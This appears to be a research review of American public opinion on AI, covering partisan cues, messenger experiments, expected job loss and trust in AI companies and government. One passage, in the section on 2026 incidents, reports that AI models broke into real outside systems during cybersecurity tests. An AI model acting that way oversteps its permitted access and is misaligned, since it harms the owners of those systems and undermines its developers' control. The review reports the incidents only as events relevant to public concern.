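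Questions that name politicians produce much larger partisan gaps. In *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center reported that 73% of Democrats, compared with 8% of Republicans, said Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump has. This 65-point gap was the smallest of any policy area in the survey. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the center, said "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do". If he is right, much of the effect of party leaders' cues on opinion about AI could be still to come.

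Views of AI companies have already become more partisan. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for several other technology companies, including Nvidia and Meta. It was only 1 point for Anthropic, even though the company had angered the Trump administration earlier in 2026 by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

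Cues from the president would produce this contrast. Relative to Democrats, Republicans warmed to AI companies when he embraced the industry, but not to Anthropic, the company he quarreled with. But people who heard about the quarrel also heard what it was about, and some may have judged Anthropic's refusal on its merits. The partisan gap over OpenAI could also have widened because Democrats soured on the company while Republicans' views stayed the same. In the same poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year.

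### Political speeches without a party

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a politician takes a position on AI. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between October 10 and November 4, 2024, and randomly assigned them to read one of three political statements about automation and AI, or none.

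The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised both kinds of policy. Participants had to answer questions about their statement correctly before they could continue.

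The researchers then asked participants whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and had them write two arguments for their view. They also offered a choice of three petitions on Change.org, one matching each statement. Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how much each statement changed the answers, in percentage points.

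| Statement | Wanted intervention | Mentioned job losses | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no clear change |

The pessimistic statement had the largest effect on demand for intervention, although most people already wanted intervention. The pessimistic statement did not make people more willing to sign a petition, and the other two statements made them less willing. About 3% of participants went on to sign one, with 52% of signatures going to the balanced petition, 36% to the pessimistic one and 12% to the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians have little to gain from making AI a divisive issue, which would help explain why parties in Europe and the United States had said so little about it.

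The statements mostly affected people who had started with the opposite view. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic about AI and jobs. The pessimistic and balanced statements prompted mentions of job losses mainly among people who had been optimistic. Zaller's model could explain this pattern, since people need to know which side a speaker is on before they can reject the message as coming from the wrong side. A more mundane explanation is that people who were already worried about jobs had less room to become more worried.

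The researchers told participants that the statements were fictitious, and the imaginary politician had no name and no party. Participants could not follow a trusted leader or reject an opponent, so the experiment tests arguments far more than cues. It also measured demand for policy, which isn't the same as concern. Participants' estimates of their own chance of losing their job to technology did not differ clearly between the statements.

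About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining difference between the groups in demand for intervention. About a quarter of these participants said they had looked for a political leader's position on automation or AI, though people can also learn a leader's position without looking for it.

### The same message from different people

To measure the effect of a cue, researchers must change the speaker but not the message. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) did this with 2,142 Americans in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. Some participants read that AI saves energy and helps cut emissions, and others read that it consumes vast amounts of electricity. Within each group, the text came from either a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative)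 to +100 (positive). Those who read nothing gave an average of 8.5, and the table shows how much each text changed that average.

| Message | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI is good for the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI is bad for the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Switching from the good message to the bad one moved the average by about 50 points, while switching from the scientist to the journalist moved it by at most 2. Brodeur and colleagues measured many other outcomes, but the messenger had a clear effect on only one, how much people preferred a refrigerator with AI.

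However, the contrast between the speakers was mild. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions carried some scientific authority, and neither speaker represented a party. The gap could have been much larger if the study had compared Trump with a leading Democrat.

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey for the Institute for Family Studies in which American voters judged statements by public figures without seeing their names. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV's statement that people who build AI must cultivate moral discernment, and 44% agreed with Republican senator Josh Hawley's that AI works against the working man. Statements in favor of AI drew less agreement. The hopes of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about scientific progress drew 38%, a call to cut red tape by David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser,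 drew 35%, and the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation drew 32%.

These figures show how appealing the statements were without the speakers' names, so they could serve as the control condition in an experiment on cues. If researchers showed the same words to a second group with the names attached, any difference in agreement would measure the effect of the speaker. Catholics might agree more with the pope's statement if they knew it was his, and Democrats might agree less with Hawley's.

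*How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) describes a fuller design that randomly varies both the content and the source of messages about racial bias, automation and large language models, and measures support for regulating AI. No published result yet shows how much concern about AI changes when a real party or its leader takes a side, so the case for party cues still depends on trends that could have other explanations.

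### Warnings from AI scientists and executives

Experts can give a cue that people in both parties accept. In May 2023, many of the best-known figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement appeared between the two Pew surveys that recorded the jump in concern, and its signers had no obvious party allegiance. Concern rose in both parties, as would be expected if the statement influenced the public.

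*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes the statement as apparently the most successful effort of its kind at winning public and media attention, but finds little strong evidence that such warnings made the public more interested in regulating AI. The statement could still have frightened people without making them more interested in regulation. But Pew's figures cannot show whether concern had already risen before the statement came out.

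Experts also disagree, which should weaken the cue. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, describes very different views of how dangerous advanced AI would be. The experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. A member of the public who hears one famous researcher predict disaster and another dismiss it gets no clear signal, and may believe whichever one fits what they already thought.

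Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, used a national panel from 2023 to 2025 to compare how Americans saw AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. AI scientists scored lowest on a combined measure of qualities such as credibility, prudence and lack of bias, and doubts about their prudence lowered their score the most. But opinions of them were less politicized than opinions of the other two groups. A warning from AI scientists may therefore carry less authority than one from other scientists, though it may also divide Democrats and Republicans less than a warning about the climate would.

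Executives of AI companies profit when people trust the technology, which could make their warnings about it more believable. Axios says that executives' predictions about lost jobs are adding to Americans' apprehension, though it cites no test of this. A listener who is convinced by an executive's explanation of which jobs AI will replace has also acquired a reason to worry, whereas a cue in the strict sense would work even without an explanation.

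### Does the news lead or follow?

Most people hear politicians and experts through the news, so the amount and tone of coverage should affect how far their cues reach. In *What Moves Public Opinion?*, Page, Shapiro and Dempsey compared network television news with changes in Americans' policy preferences between surveys. News content accounted for a high proportion of those changes. News commentators and experts had a strong effect in the direction they argued for. Popular presidents also tended to move opinion their way, but unpopular presidents did not, and interest groups tended to push opinion away from their own positions. If AI companies are like other interest groups, their reassurances could make people more worried.

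Page and colleagues note that commentators may have reflected a national consensus instead of creating it. News coverage of AI may likewise reflect public concern instead of causing it. Editors publish more stories on subjects that worry their readers, and worried readers click on more of them. ChatGPT could also have increased both coverage and concern, even if neither affected the other.

Comparing headlines from before and after ChatGPT's release would show whether coverage became more frequent or more negative, but not which of these explanations was right. Researchers would need to measure coverage and concern every week or month to see which changed first. Better still, they could look at weeks when an unrelated event, such as a war or an election, pushed AI out of the news. If concern fell in those weeks while AI development continued as before, coverage would be the likely cause.

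The political slant of news coverage is a poor match for the difference between the parties in concern about AI. Neuroscience News describes an analysis of more than 7,500 articles in which liberal outlets were more negative about AI than conservative ones, partly because they worried that it would amplify racial, gender and income disparities. If people took their level of concern from the tone of the news they preferred, Democrats should have been the more concerned party all along, but Republicans were more concerned by a wide margin in Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys. Many people follow outlets with no strong slant, or get little news at all, so the tone of partisan media may not reach enough of them to matter.

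### Choosing a messenger

If people mostly follow those they trust, communicators should put more effort into choosing who delivers a message than into refining it. A short warning from a Republican senator should then worry Republicans more than a careful explanation from a researcher they have never heard of.

The experiments so far give little support to this advice. In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, content mattered far more than the messenger, and Battiston's statements changed opinions even though nobody had a reason to trust the speaker. In the experiment with Trump and Biden, arguments still persuaded people when their own party's leader took the opposite position. The prediction could still hold for party leaders speaking about AI. They are the messengers most likely to matter, but researchers have tested them least.

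A campaign that recruits one party's best-known figure may win over that party's supporters but teach the other party's supporters that worrying about AI is for their opponents. In the invented example, a warning from Democratic leaders persuades 63% of attentive Democrats and 9% of attentive Republicans, while a warning from both parties' leaders persuades 63% of each. Joint statements and speakers with no party avoid this risk, but they may attract less attention.

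A direct test of whether the messenger matters more than the content would need two messages, one alarming and one reassuring, each of which researchers could honestly attribute to either a Republican or a Democrat. Each participant would read one message from one speaker and then report their concern. If the messenger matters more, attributing the alarming message to a Democrat instead of a Republican should change Republican participants' concern more than having the Republican give the reassuring message instead.

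## Expected job loss and other harm

In the experiments on elite cues, what people read about AI usually mattered more than who had written it. This is consistent with the simplest account of public concern, that people worry because they expect AI to do particular kinds of harm. They base that expectation on what they have seen AI do, what they have heard about it and what they conclude from both.

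If public concern about AI comes from the harm people expect, it should be higher among people whose work AI can do. It should also vary between uses of AI, depending on the harm people expect from each, and change when events give people new reasons for concern. A single feeling about AI would not produce these patterns.

Expectations of harm can explain concern even if they are inaccurate, because people can reason sensibly from mistaken ideas about what AI is and how far it has spread. In a late 2024 survey by Battiston and colleagues, only 24% of people correctly answered that language models, the systems behind chatbots, work by prediction. Most also overestimated how many industrial robots their country had.

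### More people expect fewer jobs

In 2024 and June 2026, Pew Research Center asked Americans how AI would affect the number of U.S. jobs over the next 20 years. The share expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% to 71%, while the share expecting more stayed at 5%. Job loss was already among the top reasons for concern in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The table shows the results by age, with the change in general concern over the same two years in the last column.

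| Age | Expected fewer jobs, 2024 | Expected fewer jobs, 2026 | Change (points) | Change in "more concerned than excited" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | +12 | +16 |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | +8 | +4 |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | +3 | −9 |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | +5 | 0 |

The four groups rank in the same order by how much their expectation of job loss grew and by how much their general concern grew. None of the psychological accounts predicts this. But two rankings of four groups would match by chance one time in 24, and the smaller changes are within sampling error.

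Even if fear for jobs and wider concern about AI matched perfectly, that would not show that the first caused the second. Alarming news about AI could have raised both. Young adults largely think AI will make it harder to be creative and to connect with other people, and those who turned against AI for such reasons may then have become more inclined to expect severe job losses. The people who changed their answer about jobs also may not be the same people who changed their answer about AI overall.

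The increase in the share of young adults who expect fewer jobs is too small to explain all of the rise in their concern. If every additional person under 30 who expected fewer jobs had also become more concerned than excited, concern would have risen by 12 points, not 16. A realistic figure is lower. For example, if 65% of those who expect fewer jobs are concerned, compared with 25% of everyone else, a 12-point rise in the first group would add about 5 points to concern (0.12 × 40). But young adults who already expected job losses may have come to expect larger or earlier ones, which Pew's question would not measure.

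Expected job loss has a harder time explaining the trend among adults aged 50 to 64, who became slightly more likely to expect job losses but clearly less concerned about AI. People aged 65 and over are the least likely to expect fewer jobs, yet they have the highest general concern. If expected harm explains their concern, the harm must mostly be something other than unemployment.

### Workers who have seen AI do the work

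Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed roughly 25,100 US workers in six rounds between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. The average was 21% in occupations where language models can do more of the tasks, and 16% in occupations where they can do fewer.

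Workers who used AI on the job were more worried than those who did not (25% vs. 18%), the opposite of what the unfamiliarity account predicts. Among users in the same broad occupation and demographic group, each additional ten hours of use a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 points higher. This difference is modest because the median user spends only five hours a week with AI.

Workers with above-average fear were also more likely to use AI for programming, mathematics or designing technology. Nearly half of the less fearful users used it for writing help, compared with about a third of the more fearful. Hartley and colleagues suggest that people who watch AI do a central part of their job learn that it could replace them, while people who use it for drafts find that it speeds them up. Another possibility is that workers who already fear for their jobs use AI more to keep up.

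Job losses have not yet matched these fears. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically clear effect of generative AI on layoffs or job postings in the more exposed occupations, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out large-scale job losses so far. Workers may still be right about the next two years, but their estimate looks high beside the 13% chance of losing a job for any reason within a year that US workers gave in a 2024 New York Federal Reserve survey. At that rate, the risk over two years is about 24% (1 − 0.87²), so the workers' estimate could be right only if AI alone accounted for most of that risk.

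Workers' estimates also varied widely around the average. Among those who did not use AI, 53% put their chance of losing their job to it below 5%, compared with 40% of users. One in ten users put the chance above 50%.

Exposure to AI doesn't worry workers everywhere. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), drawing on evidence from Western Europe, reports that highly exposed workers tend to expect better pay and job prospects because AI will make them more productive. A translator and a surgeon may both work in exposed occupations, yet one may expect to lose their livelihood while the other expects less paperwork. To predict who will worry, researchers need to know how people think AI will affect exposed jobs.

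### Replacing workers or helping them

In a study published in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, Borwein and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians in November 2023. They asked how AI would affect wages, hiring, prices and product quality, and whether it would replace workers or make their work easier.

The researchers then used latent class analysis, which looks for groups of people who answer several questions in similar ways. The method assumes that each group has its own probability of giving each answer, and that answers to different questions are independent within a group. For example, if 80% of one group expect AI to replace workers and 70% expect lower wages, about 56% should expect both (0.8 × 0.7). The method then finds the group sizes and probabilities that best reproduce the combinations of answers people gave.

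The four groups in *Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) are Complementers, who see AI as a tool that improves what people can do; Substituters, who see it as a replacement for people; Skeptics, who doubt that it will have the effects its promoters promise; and Uncertains, who don't know what to expect. A feeling that AI is good or bad could separate Complementers from Substituters, but it would not easily explain why some people doubt that AI will change much.

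The groups also want different things from government. Substituters were more likely to favor automation taxes, heavy regulation of AI and restrictions on immigration. Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that people with a more hopeful view preferred to help workers adapt through retraining, education and support for those moving to new industries. Both preferences fit the groups' beliefs, because retraining is useful if there will be new jobs to train for and much less useful if machines will do those jobs too.

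Two details fit less well with the idea that people simply reason from causes to effects. Restricting immigration would not slow AI, so some Substituters who support it may want to protect jobs from every threat, whatever they believe about AI. And *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, an earlier version of the study, reports that people who see AI as a threat expect it to harm consumers as well as replace workers. Cheaper labor would normally lower prices. People could reasonably believe that companies will keep the savings, but a general dislike of AI would also lead them to expect harm of every kind.

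Beliefs also differed by party, so some people may have taken theirs from politicians. A single survey cannot show which came first. Magistro's next project, described in the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*, will repeat a short version of the questions four times over 18 months, with 2,000 Americans each time.

### Fear for one's own job and fear for the country

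*What if you see it?*, a seminar summary from the Italian research institute FBK-IRVAPP, describes an experiment by Massimo Anelli and colleagues (2025) that changed workers' exposure to AI instead of comparing workers who already differed. The researchers showed workers in 176 occupations and three countries videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation.

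Battiston and colleagues report that the videos affected support for an automation tax and for regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. Redistribution helps people who lose their jobs for any reason, whereas an automation tax makes sense mainly to someone who blames machines. If the videos had only made workers more pessimistic about the future, their views on redistribution should have changed as well. However, these are opinions about policy, and a worker can want AI regulated without worrying much about it.

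In Battiston's experiment, by contrast, the pessimistic political statement prompted more mentions of job losses but did not raise people's estimates of their own risk. Battiston and colleagues conclude that participants worried more for society than for themselves. A video of a chatbot doing someone's daily work may make that person feel more personally threatened than a speech about the labor market does.

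People seem to worry more about AI's effects on society than on their own lives. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, surveyed 403 Americans (Travis M., *Study Report*). When asked about AI's effects on society, 55% chose one of the two highest levels of concern, compared with 35% when asked about its effects on their own lives. In total, 43% gave a higher level of concern for society than for themselves, and only 2.4% did the opposite.

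People can rationally expect AI to reduce the number of jobs without expecting to lose their own. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone could correctly expect fewer jobs, though nine in ten workers would keep theirs. Retired people have no job to lose, but most have younger relatives who do. Measures of personal exposure will therefore miss much of what concerns people.

It is unclear how severe a job loss people expect for the country. In *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, a survey by the US think tank EIG, 42% called AI a threat to "significantly reduce" the availability or quality of American jobs, 28% called it an opportunity to improve them, and 24% expected the effects to even out. The 71% who told Pew there would be fewer jobs must therefore include many who expect a fairly small reduction, or who would say gains and losses will balance if a pollster offered them that answer.

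### What people want from a judge

Expected harm should also explain why people accept AI in one role and fear it in another. Dong, Conway and colleagues (2024) tested one version of this idea with 10,000 people, 500 in each country, in *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*. They proposed that people fear AI in an occupation when they think it lacks the qualities the work requires.

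Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much a good doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist should have each of eight traits. They then rated how much AI could have the same traits "at its full potential", and how afraid they were of AI in each role. For each role, the researchers counted the traits on which AI's potential equaled or exceeded the requirement. The table shows this count for a judge, using invented ratings for one participant.

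| Trait | Needed in a judge | AI's potential | Requirement met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 95 | 70 | No |
| Competent | 90 | 85 | No |
| Intelligent | 90 | 92 | Yes |
| Sincere | 85 | 45 | No |
| Tolerant | 80 | 50 | No |
| Determined | 75 | 80 | Yes |
| Warm | 50 | 30 | No |
| Imaginative | 40 | 55 | Yes |

AI meets three of the eight requirements for a judge. Each additional requirement met was associated with about one point less fear on the 100-point scale, so someone who came to believe that AI could be as fair as a judge needs to be would be only slightly less afraid. Raising AI's fairness rating from 70 to 94 would make no difference, because 94 still falls short of the requirement and only requirements that are fully met are counted.

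The count explained only 0.4% of the variation in fear between individuals, but 40% of the variation in average fear for each occupation in each country. Part of that 40% came from differences between occupations, and the figure dropped to 15% when Dong and colleagues allowed for these.

Fear was related to how people's ratings of AI's potential compared with the demands of the role. The ratings alone had no clear relationship with fear, either for individuals or for countries. There is therefore little sign that the link arose because people who fear AI rate it low on everything, without reasoning about the job. However, some people choose high numbers on every scale, which could have hidden a relationship between fear and the ratings alone.

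AI judges were the most or second most feared in all 20 countries, and people feared them considerably more than the count of traits predicted. Perhaps people want to be able to hold somebody responsible for a prison sentence, however fair and intelligent an AI judge might be. AI journalists were among the two least feared in 17 countries.

The country rankings are another reason to ask about particular uses of AI. India, Saudi Arabia and the United States had the highest average fear, while Turkey, Japan and China had the lowest. Yet in Pew's 2025 survey, Indians were much less concerned than Americans about AI in daily life. People can be excited about AI in general and still not want it to preside over a court.

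### Sixteen concerns in order

Americans also expect harms from AI other than job loss. When participants in the Clearer Thinking survey rated their concern about 16 possible problems, misinformation, including deepfakes, came first, followed by scams and manipulation, then the use of AI for authoritarian control. The elimination of jobs came fourth. The top three scored clearly higher than everything below fourth place, but many of the lower rankings could be due to chance because neighboring scores were so close.

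People were more concerned about fraud, which is already happening and which many of them have probably encountered, than about catastrophic risks. Autonomous weapons ranked sixth, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, ranked 13th. These risks should have topped the list if dread were the main source of concern. People rated every item, including these two, as at least somewhat concerning, except the possibility that AI systems might suffer.

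Conservatives were slightly less concerned than progressives about AI increasing inequality or discrimination, subjects that were already political, and about equally concerned about the other 14 problems. The sample was small, and the list of problems left out data centers and the environment, on which Annenberg later found the widest gap between the parties.

### Did the incidents of 2026 matter?

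The summer of 2026 provides a rough test of whether concern responds to events. Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents. In each case, AI did something its makers had not intended.

The Quinnipiac University Poll asked about harm in people's day-to-day lives before and after the disclosures, and the answers hardly changed. The simplest reading is that real incidents made no difference, which is evidence against the idea that people revise their expectations in response to new information.

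But a break-in at a company's servers during a test has little to do with most people's daily lives, and many people may not have heard about it. The September question on human survival was closer to the subject, but Quinnipiac had not asked it in March. YouGov did describe concerns as rising quickly in September. A fair test would be to ask the same people, before and after an incident, how likely they think an AI system is to act against its instructions, and to ask afterward whether they had heard the news.

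In September, even after the warnings about rogue agents, 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. The top three concerns in the Clearer Thinking ranking were also all things that people do with AI.

The jump in 2023 is easier to explain with this account, because ChatGPT showed millions of people what a machine could write. But that explanation comes after the fact, and almost any change in concern follows some event. The account can be shown wrong only if researchers say in advance which events should matter and to whom. Pew's comparison on jobs starts in 2024, so it cannot show whether people began to expect more job losses when general concern jumped.

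### Reasons before or after the feeling

People who already dislike AI may cite job loss when a pollster asks them why, because it is a respectable and familiar reason. According to this objection, they do hold the opinions they state, but those opinions are not the source of their concern.

The Clearer Thinking survey gives the objection some support. People who were more concerned about one problem tended to be more concerned about all the others, even when the problems were as different as plagiarism and killer drones. The average correlation was 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. A general feeling about AI would produce this pattern, but so would a belief that AI will soon be very powerful, since that makes most of the dangers more serious, or a habit of marking every scale high. EIG likewise found that a set of pessimistic beliefs explained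 more of the variation in anxiety about AI than AI use did, but either the beliefs or the anxiety could have caused the other.

Experiments give better evidence that people respond to reasons, because researchers supply the reason and then measure what changes. Anelli's videos affected support for policies that deal with automation but not for other policies. In the 2022 experiment by Magistro and colleagues, participants judged a manufacturer's automation to be fairer when the price cuts were larger. People who judged only by a feeling about machines would have had no reason to consider the size of the cuts.

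In other experiments, giving people reasons to worry had little effect. Half of the Clearer Thinking participants read a full description of each danger, with examples, and the other half read one sentence. The longer text raised concern by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 4, which could be chance. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that reading that advanced AI might arrive sooner made people only slightly more anxious about losing their jobs. Many of these people had probably heard the arguments before, so the texts gave them no new reason to worry. Experiments have established that reasons can change judgments about AI, but not how much of today's concern began that way.

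### What accurate information should do

If concern depends on what people expect, specific and accurate information should change it in whichever direction the evidence points. Workers should lower their estimate of the chance that they will lose their job within two years if they learn that layoffs have not clearly risen in occupations exposed to AI, and raise it if they watch a language model do the hardest part of their job well. People whose estimates are furthest from the evidence should also change them the most, so the news about layoffs should affect someone who puts the risk at 60% far more than someone who puts it at 2%.

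If people weigh reasons when they judge AI, reassuring findings about layoffs should make them less concerned about jobs but not about deepfakes. If they judge AI by a general feeling, the findings should make deepfakes seem less worrying too. Researchers could test this by showing the findings to a random half of a sample, then asking everyone about both jobs and deepfakes.

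## Distrust of companies and government

Few people can check whether an AI system is safe. They get figures on layoffs or safety tests from companies, regulators and researchers, and accurate information will change their minds only if they believe it. According to the trust account of risk perception, people who cannot judge a technology's risks rely on how much they trust those who run it. An airline passenger who knows nothing about engines may fly calmly because they trust the airline and its inspectors, but would worry about the same plane if they thought its owner was cutting corners.

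Researchers call trust in companies and government "social trust." *Salient value similarity, social trust, and risk/benefit perception* (Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth, 2000) defines it as "the willingness to rely on those who have the responsibility" for managing technology, medicine and other matters of health and safety. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), Slovic argued that conflicts over risk come from distrust, not from public ignorance or irrationality. He thought modern democracy and rapid social and technological change were spreading that distrust. If he is right, teaching people how AI works will do little to reduce their concern about it.

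Slovic also proposed that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. Suppose each month without an accident raises trust in an AI company by 1 point and each month with an accident lowers it by 10. In a year with one accident, the company would gain 11 points and lose 10. A second accident in another month would leave it 10 points below where it started.

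Later surveys support the principle only in part. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, asked 396 people in Britain how various events would affect their trust in the regulation of genetically modified (GM) food. Bad events mattered more overall, but people with firm views interpreted events to fit those views. Bad news had a clearly greater effect than good news only among people in the middle. Two surveys on nuclear power and food, in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), likewise found that people's existing trust mattered as well as whether the news was good or bad. Bad news about an AI company may therefore reduce trust most among people who have not yet made up their minds.

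### Do people rely on trust because they lack knowledge?

In *Perception of Hazards*, Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000) had 91 people rate the risks and benefits of 25 hazards, how much they knew about each, and how much they trusted the authorities. People with more trust saw much less risk in hazards they knew little about, but trust made no clear difference for hazards they knew well. This finding would seem especially relevant to AI, since hardly anyone understands it well.

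A much larger study did not replicate the result. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, asked 1,070 people, mostly students and paid online participants, the original questions about 33 hazards, which did not include AI. People still saw more risk where they trusted the authorities less, but the link was weak. When trust was one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread) higher, perceived risk was 0.16 standard deviations lower. The link was slightly stronger when people felt they knew a lot about a hazard (−0.18) than when they felt they knew little (−0.15), the reverse of the original finding.

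Pauer and colleagues suggest that people rely on trust more when they lack control than when they lack knowledge. Trust predicted perceived risk slightly better among people who felt they had little personal control over a hazard (−0.13) than among those who felt they had more (−0.10). The difference is tiny, and the researchers had not planned the analysis in detail beforehand. If the difference is real, it would help explain why even people who know a lot about AI may worry about who runs it, since an engineer has no more control than anyone else over what a rival company releases.

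### The system, its makers and its regulators

Someone can trust an AI system to work well and still distrust the company that sells it. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding* (Eiser and White, 2005) reports that people tend to trust those they see as knowledgeable, similar to themselves and honest. Patients trust doctors because doctors seem competent and seem to share their concerns. People might see an AI company as highly competent but still distrust it because it seems dishonest or unlike them.

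Americans' opinion of AI's abilities has improved, but they are about as negative about it as before. According to Gallup, the share who think AI drives a car worse than people do fell by 7 points between 2023 and 2026, and the shares who think it gives worse financial or medical advice fell by 6 and 5 points. Yet almost the same share expected AI to do more harm than good in both years. Some people may even worry more as AI becomes more capable, because it becomes a greater threat to their jobs.

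In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Just 3% had a lot. In February, 59% told Pew Research Center that they had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The September figure may be higher because people distrust executives more than companies, or because trust fell between the surveys.

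Quinnipiac found that Americans worry more about people using AI to do harm than about autonomous AI (52% to 33%), which also suggests that human intentions matter. But the people they fear may be criminals or foreign governments, and someone can fear a scammer who uses a chatbot without distrusting the company that made it. Distrust of those in charge explains that fear only if people think companies or regulators should stop the scammer but won't.

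Confidence in the US government depends heavily on party. The table gives Pew's results for Americans with little or no confidence in two institutions.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
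| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Pew used different wording in March 2025, when it asked whether people trusted "the U.S." to regulate AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop report that 44% did and 47% did not. Trust was higher among Republicans (54%) than Democrats (36%).

### How closely trust, risk and policy are linked

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzes responses from 1,099 Americans who took the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey between May and July 2023. People who saw more risk in AI had less trust in AI companies (a correlation of −0.39), AI technologies (−0.43) and governments (−0.31). These correlations are stronger than those Pauer's team found for other hazards, but trust in companies still accounts for only about 15% of the variation in perceived risk.

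Most respondents seemed to think that governments could regulate AI, whether or not they trusted governments. On scales from 1 to 7, agreement that governments have the power to enforce rules effectively averaged 4.79, while trust in governments as a part of AI systems averaged 3.09. Trust in companies averaged 3.42.

Bullock and colleagues then estimated how trust and perceived risk were related to support for slowing AI development and for bans on advanced AI, such as systems smarter than humans. The table shows how many standard deviations support changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in each factor, holding constant the other factors and characteristics such as age, gender and politics.

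| Factor | Slowing AI, risk left out | Slowing AI, risk included | Bans, risk left out | Bans, risk included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | no clear link |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | +0.49 | | +0.59 |

Perceived risk was by far the best predictor of support for both policies. Once the analysis included it, the links between support and trust in companies and in AI shrank by about half or more. This could be because distrust makes AI seem riskier, which leads people to want restrictions, or because people who already fear AI come to distrust the companies building it.

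The results for trust in government depend on how trust is measured and which people are compared. The main measure combined trust with the belief that governments have the power to regulate. When trust was measured alone, its links with support for both policies fell to 0.09 or less. In a simple comparison, people who trusted governments more were less keen to slow AI down (a correlation of −0.28), because they also tended to trust companies and the technology. More trust in government went with more support for restrictions only among people with the same levels of trust in companies and in AI.

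These answers are also more than three years old. The AIMS team collected them around the time concern was rising sharply, and before supporters of the two parties swapped places in their confidence in government. The questions about "governments" might get quite different answers today.

A survey of 1,330 adults in May 2024 measured concern directly. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, asked how worried people were about eight possible outcomes, from realistic but false photos and audio meant to sway an election to robots teaching young children to read. Answers ran from 1 to 7 and averaged 4.45. The researchers compared people who differed on one attitude but were alike on the other factors, including gender, education and party. Each extra point of agreement, also on a seven-point scale, was associated with these changes:

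| Attitude | Concern | Support for developing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Science can overcome almost any problem | −0.17 | +0.22 |
| Silicon Valley should be free to innovate | −0.17 | +0.38 |
| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | +0.22 | −0.07 |

The study calls the first attitude trust in science, but it is closer to optimism about what science achieves. Someone could think well of scientists and still expect their inventions to create new problems. Willingness to let Silicon Valley innovate is closer to trust in AI's makers, and people at opposite ends of that scale differed by about one point in concern (6 × 0.17). This willingness was more than twice as closely linked to support for developing AI as it was to concern. Trust in the industry may therefore explain more about whether people want AI developed than about how much they worry about it.

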